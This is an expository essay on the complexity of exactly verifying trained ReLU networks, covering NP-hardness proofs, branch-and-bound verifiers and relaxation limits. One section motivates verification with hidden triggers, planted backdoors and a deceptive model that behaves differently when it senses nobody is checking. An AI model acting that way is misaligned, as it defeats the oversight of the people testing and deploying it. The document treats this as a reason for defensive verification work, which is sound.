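# Are Neural Networks Trained by Gradient Descent Easy to Verify Exactly?

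## The question and the argument from benign training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Verification research deals mostly with one such function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Engineers start with random weights and run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error on a set of examples. The finished network usually does well on inputs that resemble those examples, but gradient descent gives no guarantee about other inputs.

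Researchers in neural network verification try to supply that guarantee by proof. Given a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, they ask whether f(x) meets the condition for every x in X. The set and the condition together form the specification. A counterexample is an allowed input for which the network's output violates the condition. X usually contains infinitely many points, so testing can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists.

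*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and returns an advisory. In one specification that the paper proves, X contains the situations where the intruder is sufficiently far away, and the network must always return "clear of conflict". In another, X contains the situations where the intruder is close and on a collision course, and the network must never return that advisory.

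Specifications this meaningful are rare. A few sensor readings can describe an air encounter, but nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a pedestrian. According to *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), engineers therefore usually verify local properties around points in the data they already have. The most common is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given one gets the same classification. A proof of local robustness for a hundred photographs covers only the tiny regions around those photographs.

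### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves the specification for every allowed input or returns a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are faster but may return "unknown". They compute outer bounds on the network's output. If everything within those bounds meets the specification, it is proved; if not, the network may violate the specification or the bounds may just be loose. Most complete verifiers start with the same kind of bounds and then split the undecided part of the problem into cases, which is called branch and bound.

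In practice a complete verifier can also end without an answer, because it has to run under a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as a network, a specification and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown".

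Even "exact" verification can be inexact in practice, because many verification algorithms reason about real numbers while computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point very close to the boundary is a counterexample can depend on the details of the rounding.

### What NP-hardness settles

The ReLUs make exact verification difficult. Each is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs 0). Once the state of every neuron is known, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard linear programming methods answer the question quickly. However, n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one ACAS Xu network. Most of those combinations never occur or don't affect the answer, but it is hard to establish which ones.

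Complexity theorists ask whether some method could always avoid the enumeration. They call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, including many logic, routing and scheduling problems for which decades of work have found none. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no fast method for an NP-hard problem exists, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also lies in NP.

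Katz and colleagues gave the 2017 result that the rest of the field cites: deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Finding a counterexample is a problem of exactly this form. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true, a literal being a variable or its negation. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes a negation as 1 − x, and for a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

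y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if any literal is true and 0 if none is. The last neuron adds up the clauses. An input for which the total equals the number of clauses is a solution to the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all networks would be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

The theorem holds, but its published proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a part that rules out values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the original part allows all of them. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had also used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that its digits stay within a polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active and inactive neurons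 instead.

The complementary problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is in coNP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes this "for every input" form as coNP-complete and as what complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a kind of evidence for "no counterexample exists" that is short in every case.

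All of this concerns the worst case. Under the usual assumption, the theorem rules out a method that is fast on every instance, but it leaves open how many instances are slow and whether any of them arise in practice. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this. They expected their program to perform poorly in the worst case, but compared it to solvers for logic puzzles, whose performance in practice "can be quite reasonable". In their experiments, the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, extends the hardness result to networks with random noise on their weights, but says this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

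### The argument

An attractive line of reasoning starts from this gap:

1. The hardness proofs use networks specially built to encode puzzles.
2. Gradient training does not build such networks.
3. Complete verifiers already succeed on networks that gradient training did build.
4. So, for trained networks, one can ignore the hardness.

The argument from benign training is that trained networks have benign structure, meaning some property that lets a verifier finish far faster than in the worst case.

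Anyone can check premise 1 by reading the proofs, and it is right about Katz's proof. Sälzer and Lange note that the reduction produces "a very specific class" of instances. They then show that NP-hardness persists with one hidden layer, a single output and very modest demands on the weights, requirements they judge practical networks easily meet. So the hard networks have ordinary shapes and are unusual only in how their weights are arranged. For the argument to work, hard instances must also occur *only* in such constructions, which premise 1 does not establish and which would take a theorem to show.

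The conclusion requires a strong reading of Premise 2, that training never, or almost never, produces a network as hard to verify as one that encodes a 3-SAT formula. The weaker reading is only that gradient descent on photographs won't produce a network that encodes such a formula, and hardly anybody expects it to. Measured solving times can support the strong reading for the networks that were measured. Extending it to trained networks in general would require a theorem about the distribution of networks that gradient descent produces across data sets, architectures and random starting points.

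Premise 3 is purely empirical, and its strength as evidence depends on which networks and specifications the verifiers were run on. The conclusion goes further than any of the premises by generalizing from the networks people have verified to the ones they would like to verify.

Published sources mostly give only parts of the argument. Besides the early remark by Katz and colleagues, the blog post *toward scalable verification for safety critical deep networks at sysml 2018* (2018) suggests that steps engineers take for other reasons, such as pruning connections or storing weights at lower precision, may make networks easier to verify. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, by the pseudonymous author after_egypt, comes closer to the full argument. It proves that detecting a possible bad output in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but reports that an average-case version, in which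 the network comes from a probability distribution such as the results of a training run, is "conjectured to be easy".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, has a related view about estimating a network's average output without running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* predicts that methods for this will do substantially better on trained networks than any worst-case bound ARC can prove, because trained networks have a lot of structure. This is not an endorsement of exact verification, which, unlike estimation, allows no error.

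On the other side, Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, infers from the NP-hardness of verification, among other results, that nobody can formally certify alignment over open-ended input domains. For ordinary feedforward networks, the benign-training argument applies to this inference too, because the lack of a fast method for all networks does not rule out a proof about a particular one.

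Other sceptics do not rely on complexity theory. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far larger than the tools can handle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that verification is difficult in practice beyond a few million neurons. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must bound every interaction between parts of the network, including incidental ones, and those bounds add up to a loose result. ARC's objection would stand even if premises 1 to 3 were true.

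### Three meanings of "easy"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things.

Competitions measure whether instances are *solved within a time limit*. In VNN-COMP, the timeouts for one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, six instances with one-hour timeouts or a hundred with 3.6-minute timeouts. A high score means that the tools finished on those networks and specifications, on that hardware, but it doesn't indicate how they would perform on networks twice the size.

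To show that instances can be *solved in time that grows slowly with size*, one needs either a series of instances of increasing size or a theorem. A hypothetical verifier might need one second for a network of 300 neurons, with the time doubling for every 20 neurons added. At 500 neurons it would need 17 minutes, which many time limits would allow, so a benchmark that stopped there would show the verifier doing well. At 1,000 neurons it would need about a thousand years.

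Some facts can be proved by a short argument that a case-by-case search would miss. ARC gives the example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. Checking this by brute force takes 256 cases. But the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does, so the output must always be TRUE. With eighty inputs, the same argument would hardly be longer, but brute force would take more than 10²⁴ cases.

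Whether such arguments always exist is also an open question. If every true claim of the form "no bad input exists" had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, which few theorists believe. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore makes a weaker conjecture about a family of logic circuits. Every circuit that avoids a certain output pattern, against enormous odds, should have a short piece of evidence, not necessarily a proof, that a checker accepts. For 99% of random circuits, the checker should accept nothing. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a version for neural networks by ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. Aaronson is sceptical because a network may avoid the bad output for an inscrutable reason that no short text captures.

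The meanings are only loosely linked. If a complete verifier runs in polynomial time on some class of networks, the record of its run is a proof of polynomial length, so slow growth implies short proofs. The converse fails because a short proof may exist and still be very hard to find. For the corresponding problem with explanations, ARC proposes building them alongside the network during training, using no more compute than the training itself. Success within a time limit implies neither slow growth nor short proofs in general.

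### Why the question matters for safety

A model may behave well except under a rare trigger, an input condition that sets off behaviour it shows nowhere else. Somebody may have planted this behaviour, or it may have arisen in training. In a deceptive model, the trigger could be a sign that nobody is checking. The claim that a model contains no such behaviour is a claim about all inputs, which is the kind a complete verifier decides.

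Random sampling is a poor substitute for exact verification. In an example from ARC, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. A tester who tried a billion random inputs would have about a one in a billion chance of seeing the behaviour. But an adversary can choose inputs deliberately, and the inputs in a long deployment may not be random either.

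For this purpose, the first meaning of "easy" would be enough if the verifier finished on the model in question and someone had defined "harmful" as a mathematical condition on outputs. A decisive answer about one deployed model is useful whatever the growth rate. But a developer deciding today whether to rely on verification for a much larger model next year needs the second meaning, and a regulator who wants to check the developer's proof without repeating the whole computation needs the third.

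## How a branch-and-bound verifier works and what makes its task easy

How long a complete verifier takes depends on how many cases it must examine before it can stop, not just on the network's size. On the same network, it may need one case for one specification and hundreds of thousands for another. Most complete verifiers generate these cases by branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier methods, including Katz's Reluplex, are special cases of branch and bound.

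Bunel and colleagues also rewrite every specification in the same form. They add a final layer to the network so that the specification holds exactly when the output is positive for every allowed input. The margin is the lowest output over all allowed inputs. The specification holds if the margin is positive. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

### The steps on a small example

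Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. Neuron A receives x₁ + x₂ and neuron B receives x₁ − x₂. The output is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the claim is that f never exceeds 2.5. In fact the maximum is 2, which f reaches wherever x₁ = 1, so the claim is true with a margin of 0.5.

A verifier usually tries to refute the claim first, because one counterexample ends the run. The standard tool is a gradient attack, which works like training but adjusts the input instead of the weights. It starts at some allowed input and moves in the direction that raises f fastest, staying within the allowed set. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), where both neurons are active and f equals 2x₁, the attack pushes x₁ up to 1 and stops at f = 2. It has found no counterexample, but this doesn't prove the claim.

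The verifier next computes guaranteed limits on every neuron, layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and f is at most 4. This bound is loose because A outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1 and B outputs 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both output 2 at once.

A tighter bound has to keep track of the inputs. Suppose a neuron's weighted input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron always passes z on; if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Either way it is stable and the verifier can treat it as an exact linear function. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable and its graph has a bend. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent graph with the smallest triangle that contains it. Two sides come from the facts that ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least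 z. The third is the straight line from the left end of the graph to the right end:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which intervals could not achieve. But 3 is still more than 2.5, so the claim remains undecided.

For deeper networks, many verifiers use a method called CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unstable neuron with a straight line above or below its graph, until a single linear function of the inputs bounds the output. Over a box of inputs, a linear function has its maximum at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. CROWN gets the bounds l and u for each hidden neuron by treating that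 neuron as if it were the output. The whole computation takes polynomial time and runs well on graphics processors.

When the bound does not suffice, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. The neuron is linear in each case. The choice of neuron matters a great deal in large networks. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Another, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for the few splits that this estimate ranks highest. Wang and colleagues compared the two rules on a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Across 100 specifications, filtered smart branching cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

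In the small example the neurons are mirror images of each other, so either will do. Splitting A first gives this run:

| Case | Upper bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All allowed inputs | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | undecided, split A |
| A inactive | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2 | proved |
| A active | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3 | undecided, split B |
| A active, B inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proved |
| A active, B active | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proved |

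The verifier can also use undecided cases to look for counterexamples. With A active, the relaxed bound reaches 3 at the point (1, 1). The verifier then runs the real network on that point, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes. The output is 2, so the 3 was an artefact of the relaxation.

The finished proof is a tree with five subproblems, three of which are leaves, meaning cases that need no further split. In the worst case, both sides of the first split would have needed another split, giving four leaves and seven subproblems. Given enough time, the procedure always ends, because a case in which every neuron has a fixed state is a linear problem.

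### Tuning the bounds

CROWN can bound an unstable neuron from below with any line αz where α is between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay under the graph of ReLU(z). The best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1/2, but a slope of 1/2 gives exactly 0. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

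The β in β-CROWN concerns what the verifier learns from a split. Once it assumes that neuron B is inactive, it may also use the fact that x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 when it bounds other neurons. Plain CROWN cannot do this. Suppose that a later quantity equals x₁ − 2x₂. Over the whole square its maximum is 3. Where B is inactive, x₂ − x₁ is never negative, so adding any non-negative multiple β of it can only raise the total:

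x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ x₁ − 2x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is −x₂, which is at most 1. This lowers the bound from 3 to 1, the true maximum for that case. β-CROWN attaches such a multiplier to every split neuron and tunes all the multipliers together with the slopes.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect empty cases, which no input satisfies. For example, if one neuron receives x₁ − ½ and another receives −x₁, no input activates both. Plain CROWN still computes a bound for that combination, and the verifier may keep splitting it needlessly. With β-CROWN, the bound for an empty case improves without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues therefore call branch and bound with β-CROWN complete, whereas with plain CROWN it would still need a slow linear programming solver to detect empty cases.

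Most of the practical gain is in speed. On the CIFAR-10 network above, an older verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 branches per specification in 2,368 seconds on average, and timed out on 36% of specifications. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule examined about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. It examined roughly 5,000 times as many branches per second, partly because it runs on a graphics processor. But if the number of cases doubled with every additional unstable neuron, a 5,000-fold speed-up would let a verifier handle only about 12 more unstable neurons in the same time.

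### What the triangle relaxation cannot prove

However well a verifier tunes the slopes, its bound can be no tighter than the best one the triangle relaxation gives, and that bound can be loose even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂). A network can compute this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, its largest value is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for every ReLU network that computes this function, there is some box of inputs on which the triangle bounds are inexact.

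Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in practice, using more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that triangles can give. One of their networks had 200 hidden neurons and was trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.02, an exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that at most 13.5% of test images were misclassified or had a counterexample nearby. The best triangle bounds left 26.4% unproved, and a faster approximation to them left 35.1%. So for about 13% of images, the exact solver proved robustness but no method that relies on the triangle relaxation and never splits could do so.

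Salman and colleagues found similar gaps on untrained networks with random weights. This counts somewhat against the argument from benign training, because if ordinary training produced structure that these relaxations could exploit, the gap should be noticeably smaller in trained networks. The gap did shrink when networks were trained for provable robustness, but that procedure differs from ordinary training.

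Verifiers can get past the barrier by using inequalities that the triangle cannot express. In the example of the maximum, the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ holds whether the neuron is active or not, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle cannot express this inequality because it treats x₁ − x₂ as a single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of individual neurons that are tighter than the triangle, while *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) bounds several neurons jointly within the search. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude points the relaxation allows. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, adds them through two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. For small networks, it can also pass the whole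 problem to a general solver for mixed integer programs, in which each unstable neuron becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1.

Two such inequalities are enough to verify the small example without splitting, so the proof has one case instead of five. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, so f is at most 2. A large tree therefore shows only that this method did not find a short proof with the bounds it used, and a short proof may still exist.

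But relaxations of this kind cannot fully replace splitting. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even bounding all the neurons of a layer jointly and optimally can leave an arbitrarily large error, depending on the network. The same holds for relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them.

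Mao and colleagues also show that, for a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, their version of branch and bound with single-neuron bounds goes through all 2^(d−1) cases, while a joint relaxation needs only one. This count applies to computing the *exact* maximum, with a rule that closes a case only when no unstable neuron remains. A verifier that only has to show that the output stays below some higher threshold can often stop much earlier.

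### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also split the range of an input in two. In the small example, splitting x₁ at 0 changes the range of both neurons at once. The half with negative x₁ gets a bound of 4/3, which is low enough. The other half gets 8/3, which is slightly too high, but splitting it again at ½ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which are both low enough. The proof again has five subproblems. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) lists the main advantages of this approach as that each piece is still a box and that the verifier can tighten the bounds of every neuron on a smaller box.

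Splitting the input ranges works well when there are only a handful of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and cutting each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes neuron splits as more effective for large networks. Tools combine the two methods. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. They also describe Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the already proved parts of a case under either kind of splitting. On one family of control problems, it cut the running time by more than half.

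Input splitting can fail when the margin is zero. The claim "f is at most 2" is true, and the neuron splits in the table prove it because every leaf has a bound of exactly 2. Triangle bounds with input splits alone cannot prove it. Neuron B is unstable in any box that contains the corner (1, 1), and the bound stays slightly above 2 however small the box becomes.

### What makes an instance easy

In the small example, a verifier would immediately prove that f stays below 3.5, because the first relaxed bound is 3. It would also immediately disprove that f stays below 1.9, because the gradient attack finds f = 2. The verifier has to split only for thresholds between the true maximum and the relaxed bound. An instance is easy when the gap between the two is small compared with the margin, or when a few splits close it.

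The verifier never needs to split a stable neuron, so a network with k unstable neurons requires at most 2^k cases, regardless of its total number of neurons. If 20 of a network's 300 neurons are unstable, there are at most about a million cases, which a modern verifier can get through. With 60 unstable neurons, the maximum is about 10¹⁸. Some training methods greatly reduce k.

Tight bounds make more neurons stable and shrink the triangles of those that remain unstable. The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where its upper side lies −lu/(u − l) above the true value. For l = −2 and u = 2 that error is 1. For l = −0.1 and u = 2 it is less than 0.1, so a neuron that is only just unstable adds little error. Salman and colleagues point out that loose bounds in early layers also loosen the bounds in later layers, which is a particular problem in very deep networks.

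A wide margin absorbs such errors. In robustness specifications, the margin depends largely on how far the input may move. If that distance is tiny, nearly all neurons are stable and the margin is wide, while if it is large, an attack quickly finds a counterexample. The difficult distances are in between, and that range is not small. On MNIST networks with ordinary training, Salman and colleagues found that the largest distance at which relaxations could prove robustness was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which a gradient attack succeeded.

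Having few inputs limits the number of cases that can occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the square along a straight line and is active on one side and inactive on the other. A hundred lines divide the square into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations of states for a hundred neurons can occur. With thousands of inputs, this limit is so high that it hardly restricts anything.

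Only part of this list concerns the network. The number of inputs is fixed before training starts, and whoever writes the specification chooses the permitted distance. Bunel and colleagues built test sets with many distances on the same network and concluded that difficulty depends on the distance as well as on the size. On a 200-neuron MNIST network tested by Salman and colleagues, the exact solver left about 3% of images undecided after an hour each when pixels could change by 0.02, 28% at 0.03, and 41% at 0.05. Current verifiers are much faster than that 2019 solver, but difficulty still depends on the specification, so a claim that trained networks are easy to verify needs to state which specifications it covers.

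### Why the tree is usually small, and when it isn't

Verifiers rarely have to check close to 2^k combinations. When a bound suffices after d splits, the verifier skips the up to 2^(k−d) combinations below that point. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, which makes some of them stable. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that stable neurons don't need to be branched on. Other combinations turn out to contain no inputs.

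Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN builds on five small image networks. The reported sizes ranged from 163 to 2,535 subproblems. A tree with 2,535 subproblems has fewer than 1,300 leaves, while splitting on just 11 unstable neurons could produce 2,048. Bounds also improved quite steadily down the tree. On four of the networks, 97% to 99% of root-to-leaf paths contained no split that made the bound worse, though on the fifth the figure was 72%.

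Most of the work goes into a small minority of specifications, which an average doesn't show. In the tests by Wang and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 network, the faster version of β-CROWN solved over 90% of the specifications within ten seconds and timed out on 3% after an hour. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in the average, and the other 97 specifications averaged about ten seconds. On a deeper network from the same benchmark, the average was 41 branches and nothing timed out. So the same method can need a few dozen branches or several hundred thousand on similar networks.

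Refuting a specification takes only one input that violates it, and the gradient attack may find one in a fraction of a second regardless of how many neurons are unstable. A proof has to close every leaf. If even one is still open when time runs out, the verifier returns no decisive answer, even if it has closed thousands of others. It still has a valid bound on the output, the worst bound among the leaves examined so far, which can be useful to someone who would accept a weaker claim.

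Refutations can still take a lot of computation. Counterexamples may occupy a tiny region, and the gradient elsewhere may not lead towards it. Then the attack fails, and the verifier has to bound and discard one case after another, as it would for a proof, until a point it tries happens to lie in that region.

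## What complexity theory says about networks nobody designed to be hard

The argument from benign training depends on hard-to-verify networks being unusual. The network that Katz and colleagues derived from a 3-SAT formula does look unusual, because it has a separate part for each clause and exactly chosen weights. Training aims for neither. Theory would support the argument if verification became fast once a network lost such features, but several theorists have removed them one by one, and verification has mostly remained hard.

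### Few layers, plain weights, few inputs

Sälzer and Lange removed the depth. Their network has one hidden layer and computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The first sum runs over the n variables, and two ReLUs produce each of its terms. The second runs over the clauses, with q₁, q₂ and q₃ as the literals. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts 1 for each false clause. So some input gives y = n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

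The problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whichever two numbers are chosen. Sälzer and Lange conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a practically relevant class of networks with fast verification. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does help, because a verifier can then try every combination of their states.

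Verification is also hard for ordinary specifications. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies checking two of them as coNP-complete: that raising an input never lowers the output, and that a private part of the input has no influence on the output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that for networks run in a loop, a width of four neurons is enough to make verification hard.

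In the 3-SAT constructions, the number of inputs grows with the formula, so perhaps the hardness comes only from having many inputs. That would be good news, because researchers often assume that high-dimensional data such as photographs lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. A hidden layer of n neurons divides a space of d inputs into at most about nᵈ regions, and the network is linear in each. A verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each one. With 1,000 neurons, there are up to about 10⁶ regions for two inputs, 10¹⁵ for five and 10³⁰ for ten.

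Listing the regions takes polynomial time for any fixed d, but d is in the exponent. A much better method would take a time such as 2ᵈ × n, or about a million steps for ten inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method of this kind can decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Their proof encodes the search for k mutually connected points in a graph as a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. If 3-SAT requires exponential time, as most theorists suspect, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Depth also increases the exponent, which is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With unlimited depth, the problem is NP-hard even for a single input. The only networks these results don't cover are those with both few layers and few inputs.

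### Whether random noise removes the hardness

These constructions still rely on exact numbers. In Sälzer and Lange's network, the answer depends on whether the output can equal n/2 exactly, so a slight change to one weight can change the answer. Gradient descent produces weights like 0.4817 rather than exactly ½. Perhaps any slight change to a hard network's weights makes it easy to verify.

Smoothed analysis can test this suspicion. An adversary picks the worst instance, random noise shifts its numbers slightly, and the theorist averages the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this approach in 2004 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though some linear programs make it very slow. Soltanalian applies it to exact verification. The adversary chooses any network, and independent Gaussian noise shifts every weight and bias. A final step rounds the results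 and limits them to between −2 and 2. The specification doesn't change, and the verifier must give the exact answer for the noisy network.

The proof starts from a stronger version of 3-SAT. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The proof needs this gap because a formula without a solution may still have an assignment that leaves only one clause false, and a single clause would make only a small difference to a network's output.

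Each clause becomes four ReLUs. The first three each take one literal, with value q, and compute ReLU(q − ½), which the output layer multiplies by ⅔. The fourth computes ReLU(a − ⅓), where a is the average of the three literals, and the output layer subtracts the result. If all inputs are 0 or 1 and k of the three literals are true, the first three neurons add k/3 to the output, and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. A true clause therefore contributes ⅓, however many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes 0.

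Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot do better. Measure how far each literal's value is from the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the sum of these distances for one clause. The clause's contribution works out as

min(a, ⅓) − D/3,

which is never more than ⅓. Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals had values of at most ½, so each value was the same as its distance from 0. Then a equals D/3, and the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding. Rounding therefore never lowers the output g, and for a formula with m clauses

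max g = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

If the formula has a solution, the maximum is m/3. If every assignment leaves a tenth of the clauses false, the maximum is at most 3m/10. The specification requires the output to stay at or below 19m/60, halfway between these two values, so in either case the maximum is at least m/60 from the threshold.

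Soltanalian then sets the standard deviation of the noise to 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases. Adding up their largest possible effects on the output gives an average shift of at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.0167m. A sum of so many independent errors is rarely far from its average, so the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The proof uses formulas with m ≥ 64 clauses, so the chance that the noise changes the answer is less than 1 in 2,500.

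This works because the margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses. Soltanalian illustrates this with networks made of up to 128 identical blocks of eight clauses. The noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every block contributed to the margin, but when only one block contributed, it fell from 0.0012 for a single block to 0.0000085 for 128. An ordinary 3-SAT reduction would therefore not have been enough, because a single false clause may decide the answer.

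Suppose that some complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on these noisy networks. Anyone could then solve Håstad's problem by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier for up to 100 times its expected time. This method fails only if the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time, or the computer approximates Gaussian noise too inaccurately. The last two each have a probability of at most 1%. All of NP would therefore lie in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised method can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most a third. Very few theorists believe that NP lies in BPP, and unless it does, no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every base network, even if the networks are restricted to one hidden layer and at most three inputs per neuron.

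### How much the noise result proves

In this theorem, an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian writes that the theorem does not predict running times for networks trained on any particular data. It also does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons, or wide margins produced by training.

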